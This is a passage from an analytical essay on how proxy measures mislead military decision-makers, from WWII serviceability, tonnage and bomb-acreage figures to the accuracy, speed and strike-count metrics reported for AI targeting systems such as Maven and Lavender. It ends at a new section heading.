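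The paper's example of a training airfield shows how the new approach differed. Twenty aircraft can use the airfield at once for ten hours a day, and about 20 days a month are fit for flying, so its capacity is 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 hours a month. Training aircraft spend about three hours in every ten taxying and refuelling, so the unit needs 28 serviceable aircraft to keep 20 in use. It also keeps a reserve, about half of which is unserviceable. The planners want these faulty aircraft so that the ground crews have work when bad weather stops the flying, although an officer trying to raise his serviceability figure would want to get rid of them.

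Planners could also save labour by changing how men worked. In the paper's illustration, 15 men who finish a minor inspection in one day use about 120 man-hours, while five men who take a week use 160. More maintenance was not always better. Waddington, who later wrote a history of the section, reported that unplanned repairs were most frequent just after a routine inspection, which suggested that inspections were causing some of the faults.

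Flying hours are still a proxy. A squadron can fly many hours where there are no U-boats, as the inshore patrols did, and its hours per man will look excellent. Dividing by flying hours can also mislead, as in the Air Ministry's example of accident rates in Transport Command. Suppose crews have one accident in every 100 flights while taking off or landing, and one in every 1,000 hours en route. In 1,000 hours of five-hour sorties, they will make 200 flights and have three accidents. With ten-hour sorties, they will make 100 flights and have two. Accidents per 1,000 hours fall by a third, although no part of the flight has become safer. The Air Ministry thought longer sorties probably explained part of the fall in accident rates during the war.

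The main fault of the serviceability target was that it was a poor proxy. It also left some room for error and gaming, since an engineer officer could pass a doubtful aircraft as fit, out of optimism or to please headquarters, and a commander could keep aircraft on the ground shortly before an inspection. In its account of the trial, the Air Ministry doesn't accuse anyone of either. It says flying was low because nobody had worked out how much the ground crews could support.

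### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a more general problem in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). The British authorities had tried to control the money supply by relying on a statistical relation between money and interest rates, but the relation broke down when they used it to make policy. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something, a generalisation now known as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in 1997, gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

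This can happen with serviceability. Suppose two squadrons of 12 aircraft each fly two sorties a day. The better ground crew takes one day to return an aircraft to service after a sortie, so its squadron has two aircraft under repair and a serviceability of 83 per cent. The other crew takes two days, so its squadron has four under repair and a serviceability of 67 per cent. As long as both squadrons fly equally often, serviceability is a good guide to the quality of their ground crews.

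Headquarters notices this and orders every squadron to reach 83 per cent. The weaker squadron can comply immediately by flying one sortie a day instead of two, which leaves it with two aircraft under repair. Both squadrons now report 83 per cent, so headquarters can no longer tell which ground crew is better, and the two squadrons together fly a quarter fewer sorties than before.

The second commander has not falsified anything, and he may think he is doing exactly what headquarters wants. The regularity in Goodhart's law can therefore collapse without gaming, although gaming is one cause. The law doesn't describe every bad measure, because some proxies have little connection with the result even before anyone sets a target for them.

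Pressure to raise a figure does less harm when the easy ways to raise it are unavailable. If headquarters also required each squadron to fly 600 hours a month, the weaker squadron could reach 83 per cent serviceability only by repairing its aircraft faster.

### The tonnage war

Dönitz judged the U-boat campaign by the tonnage of merchant shipping it sank. The usual unit for merchant ships, the gross register ton, equals 100 cubic feet of enclosed space. Sinking a 5,000-ton ship therefore added 5,000 tons to the total whether the ship was bringing tanks to Britain or returning to America empty.

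He gave his reasons in his war diary on 15 April 1942, in an entry that Walton quotes. The enemy's shipping was "one large whole", he wrote, so it didn't matter where a U-boat sank a ship, and U-boats should go wherever they could destroy tonnage most efficiently.

This was a reasonable argument. If a U-boat sank a freighter off Brazil, the Allies could replace it with one from the North Atlantic, but Britain would still lose deliveries. The Allies also had to protect ships in every ocean, which spread their escorts and aircraft thinly. The measure was clearly connected to Germany's aim. Baxter writes that Britain lost over a thousand ships in 1940, totalling 4 million tons, or a quarter of its merchant shipping, and that Germany could have won by starving the country of supplies if this had continued.

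His figures also show that tonnage sunk did not capture the whole loss of British imports, which fell 62 per cent, from 68 million tons in 1939 to 26 million in 1941. Losing a quarter of the ships would by itself reduce imports by about a quarter. Further sinkings in 1941 would explain some of the rest, but ships were also making fewer voyages because of convoys, longer routes and crowded ports, and Britain had lost its suppliers in occupied Europe. A U-boat that forced a convoy to take a long detour reduced Britain's imports without adding to the tonnage sunk.

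Whether it mattered where a ship was when it sank depends on how far ahead the Germans were looking. Suppose a U-boat can sink either two loaded ships near Britain or three empty ones in the Caribbean, all of 5,000 tons, and each ship would otherwise deliver five cargoes a year:

| | Two loaded ships near Britain | Three empty ships in the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage sunk | 10,000 | 15,000 |
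| Cargoes lost at once | 2 | 0 |
| Cargoes lost within three months | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Cargoes lost within a year | 12 | 15 |

The Caribbean is the better choice if the war will last at least five more months and nobody replaces the sunken ships. If shipyards can replace them within three months, the loaded ships are the better target. By 1943 the Allies were building merchant ships much faster than Germany could sink them, so the merchant fleet was growing even in months when the U-boats reported high total sinkings.

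### Did the measure draw U-boats to easy waters?

In the first half of 1942 the U-boats did very well off the American coast, where the US Navy was unprepared. Their success ended when the Navy adopted convoys and organised air patrols that June, and in August the U-boats returned to attacking convoys in the mid-Atlantic. After heavy losses in May 1943, Dönitz moved them again, mainly to the Caribbean, to attack ships carrying oil and other raw materials.

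Pursuing tonnage therefore led Dönitz to send U-boats to weakly defended waters, as he openly intended, but also to send them back to the convoys when no such waters remained. According to The Naval Review, he had learned as a U-boat captain in the First World War that attacking a ship in convoy was extremely hazardous.

Dönitz believed that sinkings would hurt the Allies wherever they occurred, so he was not gaming the figures. Walton also considers the moves logical, but argues that they delayed any fundamental reassessment of German tactics and technology, and that Dönitz did not look to scientists and engineers for ways to improve his submarines until the summer of 1943. A single total for all oceans made this delay easier. When escorts became stronger in one area, moving to another could restore the monthly figure while the U-boats' ability to fight a defended convoy continued to decline.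 Separate totals for defended and undefended waters would have shown that decline.

Better figures might still have given the Germans little warning. Walton reports that they sank 108 ships in March 1943 and lost 14 U-boats, a rate of nearly eight ships per U-boat. An analyst who followed this exchange rate instead of tonnage would have had no obvious reason for alarm in March, yet two months later the Germans withdrew from the North Atlantic.

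Dönitz also used tonnage to judge orders from above. In the autumn of 1941, Hitler insisted on keeping at least ten U-boats in the Mediterranean and another 15 outside the approaches to Gibraltar, which roughly halved the number available for the Atlantic. Those in the Mediterranean sank little, so their mission looked like a mistake when judged by tonnage. Using tonnage alone assumes that the war on merchant shipping is the purpose that counts, but Hitler had sent them to help secure the Mediterranean for the Axis. The few warships and merchant ships they sank could have mattered more to the fighting in North Africa than their tonnage suggests.

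### What the captains claimed

The tonnage figures came from captains, who often could not see clearly what they had hit. They attacked mostly at night, and many dived to escape the escorts before they could see the result. A torpedo that explodes at the end of its run sounds much like a hit. Captains had to estimate a ship's size from its dark outline, and two might claim the same ship. An honest captain could make any of these mistakes, and most would increase his total.

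Captains also had reason to make optimistic estimates. Early in the war, sinking about 100,000 tons usually earned a captain the Knight's Cross, one of Germany's highest decorations, and official bulletins announced the leading aces' scores. The Germans credited Joachim Schepke, one of the most celebrated aces, with more than 200,000 tons by the end of 1940. Post-war comparison with Allied records reduced his total for the whole war to about 155,000 tons, so the German figure was at least a quarter too high.

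That gap doesn't show whether Schepke lied, because consistently rounding up every doubtful ship could produce the same total without deliberate deceit. Other captains suspected him of exaggerating, and he had a motive, but he also fought at night against convoys, where mistakes were easiest to make. To establish intent, a historian would need further evidence, such as a crewman's account or a log that contradicted the claim.

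Even honest errors could distort decisions if they were larger in some waters than in others. A captain who stopped a lone ship could sometimes read its name or question survivors, while one attacking a convoy had to leave quickly. If, for example, captains overestimated by 10 per cent against lone ships and 50 per cent against convoys, two U-boats that each sank 10,000 tons would report 11,000 and 15,000. This would make attacks on convoys look more productive than they were and partly offset the attraction of easy waters.

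The tonnage war therefore relied on a debatable proxy that was also badly miscounted. The proxy best suited a long war in which the Allies could not replace their ships. The miscounting did harm whatever the right strategy was, because Dönitz had to estimate how close he was to success from figures that were too high. Rewards for tonnage made deliberate exaggeration likely in some cases, but the totals can't show how common it was.

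### Tons of bombs and acres of city

Bomber Command's simplest measure was the weight of bombs its aircraft dropped. It measured effort, so a ton of bombs dropped in a field counted as much as a ton dropped on a factory. Choosing nearer targets let bombers carry less fuel and more bombs, so a commander could raise the tonnage without doing more damage.

For the first two years of the war, the command was also badly mistaken about where its bombs were falling. In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant, reported on about 630 photographs that crews had taken on night raids that summer. Of the crews who believed they had attacked the target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so many of the bombs that Butt counted as successful had probably missed too.

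Senior officers objected that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties and might not show an aircraft's own bombs bursting. With 630 photographs, chance would normally shift a result of one in three by no more than about four percentage points, or somewhat more if crews on the same raid tended to make the same errors. A biased choice of crews could have mattered more than the size of the sample. If squadrons gave their few cameras to their best crews, the true figure was worse than Butt's.

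The crews' reports appear to have been honest miscounts. Crews were navigating over a blacked-out country, often above cloud, and had few ways of discovering their mistakes. Some later errors had a mixture of causes. On many raids the bombing crept backwards from the aiming point because each crew released its bombs a little early, at the nearest fires. Releasing early shortened the time under fire, so fear is enough to explain it, without assuming that crews were trying to improve a score.

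From 1942 the command increasingly attacked whole cities, and its staff used reconnaissance photographs to measure how many acres of buildings it had destroyed. Acreage was a clear improvement on tonnage because it excluded bombs that fell in fields. The American study of bomber practice similarly improved on tonnage by allowing for accuracy.

But acreage favoured places that burned easily. In March 1942 Bomber Command burned much of Lübeck, an old port with many closely packed timber buildings. Harris wrote in his memoirs that it was not a vital target, but that he thought it better to destroy a moderately important industrial town than to fail to destroy a large one. His choice resembles Dönitz's preference for weakly defended waters. It would be unfair to call it gaming, because Harris, like Dönitz, stated it openly, and he also wanted to test whether his force could burn a city at all.

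Acreage also left out what had stood on the ground. An acre of houses counted the same as an acre of workshops, and the deaths of the people who lived in those houses were not counted as a harm. A factory that had lost its roof might still have usable machine tools under the rubble.

Harris nevertheless used this kind of damage to forecast the end of the war. In December 1943 he told the Air Ministry that by the following April his Lancaster bombers could devastate Germany so badly that its surrender would be inevitable. Acreage could show whether he was on course to destroy a given share of Germany's cities, but not whether surrender would follow. No country had yet surrendered because of such destruction, and Germany fought on until May 1945.

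### Acres and man-months

Counting man-months, as Morse and Kimball proposed, would have moved the measure closer to war production. Two imaginary raids, scored by the work lost and the work of repair, show how much the result could differ from a count of acres:

| | Raid on an old city centre | Raid on a factory district |
|---|---|---|
| Acres destroyed | 500 | 50 |
| Workers absent or idle | 40,000 for half a month | 10,000 for three months |
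| Man-months of work lost | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Man-months of repair | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Total man-months | 22,000 | 35,000 |

The raid on the city centre is ten times as effective as the raid on the factories when measured by acreage, but the factory raid is about 1.6 times as effective when measured by man-months.

Man-months are still an imperfect measure. A month's work in a furniture factory counts the same as a month's work in a ball-bearing plant, although losing the furniture would hardly affect the army. A firm may also make up lost work through overtime, or keep its customers supplied from stock. If the Germans put off rebuilding bombed houses until after the war, the rebuilding takes no labour from the war effort. An analyst would have to know what each factory made and how quickly it recovered, and much of this was in German records that the Allies could not examine until 1945.

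### What the post-war surveys found

Hamburg shows how large the gap between acreage destroyed and production lost could be. The raids of July and August 1943 destroyed about 6,200 acres, roughly three-quarters of the city's closely built-up area, and killed tens of thousands of people. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German records and factories at the end of the war, estimated that Hamburg lost about 1.8 months of production, or 15 per cent of a year's output. Only about half of the lost output was for the armed forces.

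For Germany as a whole, the survey estimated that raids on cities reduced production by about 9 per cent in 1943 and 17 per cent in 1944. A British survey judged city bombing less effective and put more weight on the attacks on railways and canals late in the war. According to the Air Ministry's chronology, the British survey included the Bombing Analysis Unit, which the scientist Solly Zuckerman had set up in France in 1944. Zuckerman had been a leading advocate of attacking transport, so the survey was partly an assessment of his own advice, which is one possible reason for caution about its findings. Its conclusions may still be right, and Bomber Command had at least as strong an interest in the opposite ones.

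Critics of the bombing point out that German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, while the weight of bombs dropped also rose steeply. This shows that tonnage was a poor guide to whether German output would fall. But output could rise and still be well below what it would have been without the bombing, because Germany was moving workers and materials into arms production throughout this period. For example, if an index of production stands at 320 after a loss of 17 per cent, it would have stood at about 385 without that loss.

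Historians disagree about how much bombing reduced German war production. In the British official history (1961), Charles Webster and Noble Frankland concluded that the attacks on cities up to early 1944 had done much less damage to it than Bomber Command intended. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the 1943 raids on the Ruhr disrupted supplies of steel and coal so badly that arms production stopped growing for months. Richard Overy argues in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that bombing limited how much Germany could produce. He also gives weight to the guns and fighters that Germany kept at home to defend its cities and could otherwise have used against Allied armies. Measures of tons dropped, acres destroyed and man-months lost in factories do not include this effect.

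Most of this dispute is about what German industry would have produced without the raids. One way to estimate that is to compare production in bombed towns with production in similar unbombed towns. This comparison has its own bias, because German firms could move orders from damaged factories to undamaged ones. Output in the unbombed towns would then rise because of the bombing, and the difference between the two groups would overstate Germany's total loss.

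## Accuracy, speed and target counts as measures of military AI

The figures that armed forces publish about target-finding software are a modern counterpart to the tons and acres that Bomber Command reported. The best documented example of such software is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on the user's screen, and another part of the software recommends a weapon for each one. US forces used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, their 2026 campaign against Iran.

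### What Maven's figures count

Three of the six figures below come from officials. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports speeches that two of them gave that September. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gives figures from March. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* covers the first day of the Iran campaign.

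| Figure | Date | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | August 2024 | Probasco, as a goal | Tactical decisions a commander can process |
| About 20 people instead of 2,000 | August 2024 | Probasco | Staff needed to match an Iraq-war targeting cell |
| 1,000 an hour | March 2026 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency then overseeing Maven | Targeting recommendations |
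| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | 2026 | CSIS | Targets struck in Iran |
| 13,000 in 38 days | September 2026 | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | Targets struck in Iran |
| From 50,000 to over 100,000 | January to September 2026 | James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary | People using Maven |

Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that Maven had "more than 20,000" users, two months after Mazol's count of 50,000. The lower number was probably out of date, since Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives it for mid-2025. The count has probably risen again since September, because *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October. Republic World also states that Maven cut the time needed to deliver targeting information from 12 hours to under a minute, but does not say who timed it.

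If about 1,000 of the 13,000 targets were struck on the first day, the other 37 days averaged about 320 each, roughly a third as many. Planners can prepare the first day's targets months ahead, so that day's count is a poor guide to what the software adds once a war is under way.

A rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour would produce 24,000 a day, about 70 times the average number of targets US forces struck in a day. Either Maven ran far below that rate or most of its recommendations did not lead to strikes. The hourly figure measures the software's capacity, which apparently exceeded what the campaign could use.

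### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

A measure of performance, such as the share of tanks in a set of images that a model finds, shows how well a component works. It differs from a measure of effectiveness, which shows how well the operation achieves its purpose. *The Measurement of Effectiveness* (Anderson, McBryde and colleagues, 1973), a US Army pamphlet, ties each measure of effectiveness to an assigned task and a specified set of conditions, so an analyst has to state the task and conditions as well as the system.

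The same number can fall on either side of the line, depending on the task. If the task is to find tanks, the share of tanks found comes close to measuring effectiveness. If it is to stop an armoured attack, that share is only a measure of performance. As with McCue's ladder of aims for the U-boat war, each level has its own measure. A campaign against mobile missile launchers might use these:

| Level | Possible measure |
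|---|---|
| Image model | Share of the launchers in the images that the model finds |
| Targeting staff | Correct launcher positions passed on per hour |
| Strikes | Launchers destroyed, and civilians killed or injured |
| Campaign | Missiles the enemy still fires |

A gain at one level may not produce a gain at the next. For example, a model that finds 20 per cent more launchers will not reduce the number of missiles fired if the staff already know of more launchers than their aircraft can attack.

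The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks test teams to check that the metrics developers use to train and judge a model fit the mission's goals and measures of effectiveness. It warns that using the wrong metric can do more harm than using none. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers later tests under realistic conditions, requires testers to evaluate a model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Developers who knew the test data could adjust a model until it did well on those examples, and the score would be a poor measure of how it handled new ones.

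The Pentagon's leaders have emphasised other measures. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy under the slogan "speed wins". In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to measure how quickly its leading projects deploy AI and complete their operational cycles. He also wanted AI vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he gave the office 30 days to define the deployment measures and required reports at least monthly after that.

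Deployment speed and user numbers measure how much the department is doing with AI, just as tons of bombs dropped measured how much Bomber Command was doing. Neither AI measure shows whether operations have improved. Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", which could be true measures of effectiveness, but he left the AI office to define them. Their definition matters because the strategy makes future funding depend mainly on usage and mission impact, and usage is much easier to count.

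### An accurate detector that is usually wrong

The test guidance uses three standard measures for models that sort objects into targets and non-targets. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are right. Recall is the share of real targets the model finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets.

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. It examines 100,000 objects, of which one in 1,000 is a target:

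| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are targets, so the precision is about 8 per cent. The recall is 90 per cent, and the accuracy is 99 per cent because the detector correctly does not flag nearly all the harmless objects. A detector that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.9 per cent. In an extreme case from the Department of Defense's guidebook, a useless model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 per cent accurate.

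Precision depends on how common targets are. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *r* at 90 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent, the same detector gives these results:

| Share of objects that are targets | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
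| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A developer can correctly report a precision of 99 per cent for the detector if half the test images show targets, but nine in ten of its alerts will be false when a unit uses it where targets are rare. A precision figure therefore means little without the make-up of the test data. The Department of Defense's manual requires the independent data to represent real operations.

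The formula also shows that wrongly flagging fewer objects would improve precision more than raising recall would. Raising recall from 90 to 100 per cent would lift precision only from 8 to 9 per cent, while reducing the share of other objects wrongly flagged from 1 to 0.1 per cent would lift it to 47 per cent.

People can catch a false alert before it leads to a wrongful strike. If analysts reviewed the 1,089 alerts and, like the detector, passed 90 per cent of real targets and 1 per cent of other objects, they would approve 81 targets and about 10 mistakes. Precision would rise to 89 per cent, but nine more targets would be missed. This assumes that the analysts' mistakes are independent of the detector's. If both rely on the same blurred image, or if the analysts usually trust the software, they will approve many more false alerts.

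Review also takes time. One analyst would need 36 hours to check 1,089 alerts at two minutes each. If 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations an hour and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each. Some products may skip review. Whitworth said in March 2026 that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, according to an article reposted by SoylentNews.

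Test teams also have to decide how to trade precision against recall. F1, a common score that combines the two, is their harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). A detector with 90 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall has an F1 score of 72 per cent, and so does one with 60 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. Out of 100 targets, the first finds 60 and raises about 7 false alerts, while the second finds 90 and raises 60. A crew defending a ship against missiles would probably choose the second, but a staff proposing air strikes in a town should prefer the first. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that decision makers are rarely indifferent between models with equal F1 scores, and that testers should ask a model's intended users which errors matter more to them.

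Few accuracy figures for Maven are available. In tests reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven could still find more targets by searching more images. Suppose analysts have time to search 1,000 images containing 10 targets, while Maven searches 10,000 images containing 100. At those rates, the analysts would find about 8 targets and Maven would find 60. The value of Maven's detections also depends on how many false alerts come with them, which the published comparison doesn't report. Nor does it measure how well analysts perform when they use Maven, which is how the Army uses it.

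Both percentages can change. Maven was trained largely on images of deserts and did worse in other surroundings. Testers call a decline caused by changing conditions "drift", and the Department of Defense's guidebook lists the enemy's response among its causes. U-boat crews caused a similar decline in the sweep rate of British aircraft when they began to submerge in daylight. A military that learns what an image model looks for can hide its vehicles or build decoys, so a score from last year's trials may no longer apply if the enemy has changed its behavior.

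### Ten per cent of what?

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, show how a missing denominator can cause confusion. In an investigation published by the magazine +972 in April 2024, unnamed intelligence officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's identifications and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The other 10 per cent was a share of the people flagged. Republic World reports that Lavender led to civilian casualties and had a "10% false positive rate", which in the usual technical sense would mean that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the people who were not militants.

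The two meanings give very different numbers. The magazine reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. If 10 per cent of them were wrongly marked, there were 3,700 errors. If the system had screened a million adults and wrongly marked 10 per cent of those who were not militants, it would have made close to 100,000 errors, far more than the total number of people it marked.

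The Israeli military disputed the description, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This reply addresses the system's purpose more than its error rate. Recording how many proposed targets the analysts rejected, and later checking some of those they accepted and some they rejected, would help to show how much protection their examination gave.

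Uncertainty over who counts as a militant weakens the 90 per cent figure more than chance does. The same list would score differently depending on whether the checkers counted a policeman employed by Hamas. With a sample of 300, chance would normally shift the result by only three or four percentage points. The checkers also compared Lavender's output with the army's own intelligence, so an error in that intelligence could make a wrong identification look right.

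Even a perfect identification score would not measure harm to other people in a building. A strike that kills the intended man and six neighbours scores the same as one that kills only him, because the identification was correct in both cases.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI-assisted system had produced 100 in one day during the fighting of 2021. Taken literally, this is a 730-fold increase in the daily rate, but it compares a day of war with the average day of a year. The figures also don't show how many of the proposed targets were correct.

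### What a count of strikes leaves out

Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days is a count of strikes. An analyst following the wartime cases would first ask what to divide it by. Strikes per day mainly reflect how many aircraft and missiles the force had. Strikes per member of the targeting staff would be a better measure of Maven's effect, and targets destroyed per weapon would be a better measure of the quality of its recommendations.

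Someone would then have to confirm the results, because a strike may miss, hit a decoy or destroy a building that the enemy has left. Gunners' claims in 1940 were least reliable when the fighting was heaviest, and analysts also have little time to study each result when a campaign strikes hundreds of targets a day. If the staff who proposed a target also judge whether the strike succeeded, their judgment may be biased.

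It is also unclear what US forces would have achieved without the software. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the number of aircraft, the supply of guided weapons and the months of preparation could also have differed between the two periods. The analysts who studied guns on merchant ships could at least compare ships that fired with ships that did not. An equivalent test of Maven would compare two similar staffs working on the same targets, one with the software and one without it.

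The staffing comparison has the same weakness. Twenty people matching 2,000 implies a hundredfold reduction in staff, but according to Republic World the 20 did so in exercises, while the 2,000 were running a war. The comparison also seems to count only the people in the targeting cell, leaving out the engineers who maintain the software and the people who label its training images. If 200 of them supported each cell, the reduction would be about ninefold, which is still large.

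The most serious omission is civilian harm. None of the figures quoted for Maven includes the number of civilians killed or injured, and faster targeting can raise that number even as each decision becomes more reliable. Suppose a staff approves 100 strikes a day and 2 per cent hit the wrong place, then new software lets it approve 1,000 with an error rate of 1 per cent. The error rate has halved, but the number of misdirected strikes has risen from two a day to ten. If the list of targets is fixed, the faster campaign ends sooner and there are fewer misdirected strikes in total, but there are more if the staff keep adding targets because they can.

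The Department of Defense's manual has a safety clause for testers to consider, but its example is AI accidents or misuse that cause unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", with no mention of civilians. Testers could still consider civilians under other parts of the manual, which require them to examine the consequences of errors and the department's ethical principles for AI. But requiring testers to consider harm is weaker than reporting it every month. According to the article on SoylentNews, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, wrote in March 2026 that Hegseth had closed the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

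### When speed is the right thing to measure

The argument for speed is strong where targeting staff delay everyone else. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes Probasco describing how an army attacks a target without Maven. Staff collect and process the data, ask for permission, match a weapon to the target and wait for approval. They do this by hand, with delays and chances for error at each step.

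Delay matters most when the target can leave. Suppose missile launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to drive off at any moment. The chance that one is still there after *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/30):

| Minutes from sighting to attack | Chance that the launcher is still there |
|---|---|
| 60 | 14% |
| 30 | 37% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 1 | 97% |

Cutting the delay from an hour to ten minutes makes an attack five times as likely to find the launcher. For this task, speed is close to a measure of effectiveness. Cutting the delay further, from ten minutes to one, raises the likelihood by only about a third. If an officer would use those nine minutes to check the image and look for civilians, the extra speed may not be worth having. A bridge doesn't move, so the difference between an hour and a minute hardly matters when attacking one.

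Speed can also prevent errors. A strike based on an old report may hit a building that a family has since moved into. Software that saves analysts an hour of copying coordinates could give them an hour for checking, if the commander uses the time that way.

The gain from faster targeting stops when another part of the chain becomes the limit. If a staff can prepare 100 targets a day and its aircraft can attack 300, software that makes the staff ten times as fast will only triple the number of attacks. Preparing targets any faster will improve the staff's figures without affecting the enemy. US forces may have been near this point in Iran. According to Harper, Stanley told the conference that the department was very good at tactical uses of Maven, but not at connecting it to the supply chains that a war of several months would need. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) adds that the war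 had shown Stanley the need for a clearer view of the munitions inventory. He nevertheless summed up his aim as "better decisions faster". Speed is easy to measure, but a commander can tell whether a decision was better only by following what happened afterwards.

Hegseth's strategy is mostly about another kind of speed, how quickly the military puts new software into use. One argument for this is that AI models improve quickly, so a force that takes 18 months to approve one may be using a much weaker model than its opponent. Hegseth judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", in which the AI does not do quite what its users intend.

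A measure of deployment speed can't test that judgement, because it counts delays but not errors. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and it calls for the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing does not yet apply to generative AI, because the test methods are not mature enough. The manual therefore has no procedure for many of the models due to be delivered fastest.

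### Choosing a measure before the war

Wartime analysts could choose measures for a particular campaign. They knew which ships needed protection and had records of what the U-boats were doing. McCue argues that peacetime analysts find it harder to create satisfactory measures because they don't know the specifics of the war in which forces will use a weapon. An anti-submarine weapon might protect convoys, as in 1943, or hunt submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and a measure suited to one task could mislead analysts about the other.

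Many weapons also exist mainly to deter an attack. As McCue points out, nobody can count the wars that deterrence has prevented, so analysts look for substitutes. He complains that articles on how to measure effectiveness often offer only criteria for choosing a measure, or a framework for choosing the criteria. He says a useful measure of effectiveness must be one that somebody can actually measure. "Mission impact" will meet that requirement only once the Pentagon's AI office decides what to count.

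McCue also warns against feeding a convenient total into a model and treating it as a measure. Some studies of missile defence describe a system by the number of "kills" it can produce, which leaves out the problem of deciding where to send each interceptor. A system of 1,000 interceptors that each have a 50 per cent chance of success then counts the same as one of 500 perfect interceptors, since both give 500 kills. Against 1,000 incoming missiles, both systems destroy 500 on average. Against 500, the perfect interceptors destroy them all. The imperfect ones can be sent in pairs, which gives a 75 per cent chance of destroying each missile, so they destroy 375 on average.

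A count of AI-generated targets could have a similar problem. A list of 1,000 recommendations, half of them correct, contains as many good targets as a list of 500 that are all correct, but staff have to sort the longer list before they can use it.

Trials can supply some of what peacetime records lack. Testers place the targets themselves, so they know the right answers without relying on claims. They can give the software to some units at random and withhold it from others, which a commander is unlikely to do during a war. They can also rerun a scenario with a different enemy plan or with civilians on the road.

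The number of runs limits what live trials can show. If staffs without the software choose correctly in 60 per cent of cases and those with it in 80 per cent, testers need about 80 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting rare errors takes many more. If testers saw no serious mistakes in 300 cases, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such mistakes occur less than 1 per cent of the time. In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 serious mistakes.

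Simulation can provide thousands of extra cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense's guidebook quotes a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to explore the cases by simulation and then check some of the extreme ones in the real world. The guidebook adds that the simulation should run the system's actual software, because a simplified copy may not fail in the same ways. The manual also calls for tests that combine real equipment with simulated forces. This testing requires staff, and the Brennan Center reported that Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

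Trials still depend on someone's guess about how the enemy will behave and how common targets will be. McCue's work on the U-boats suggests one way to check such guesses. He tested his simple models against the record of a past campaign, and argued that analysts should do this even though a good fit doesn't prove a model true. Developers could similarly run a targeting model on images from an earlier war and compare its output with what investigators have since established was there.

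Even a well-chosen measure can narrow an analyst's view. In a 1972 letter reprinted by Anderson and colleagues, the general in charge of US Army combat developments complained that analysts chose their measures, then concentrated on them and neglected everything else that affects a battle. He wanted analysts to estimate how much of a system's real effectiveness their measures covered, and to get decision makers to accept the measures before a study began. *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, an analyst's account of mistakes caused by poorly chosen measures, recommends putting more effort into the choice, even if that leaves less for the rest of the analysis.

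The Pentagon's analysts now have the records of an actual war, the Iran campaign, so they are no longer in quite the position that McCue described. Investigators could draw 400 of the 13,000 strikes at random and establish what each one hit and whom it harmed. If 5 per cent of the strikes had hit the wrong target, their estimate of that rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. To estimate how many real targets Maven never flagged, they would also have to search a sample of the images in which the software had found nothing.

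## Rewarding a score: points for confirmed kills and trained systems

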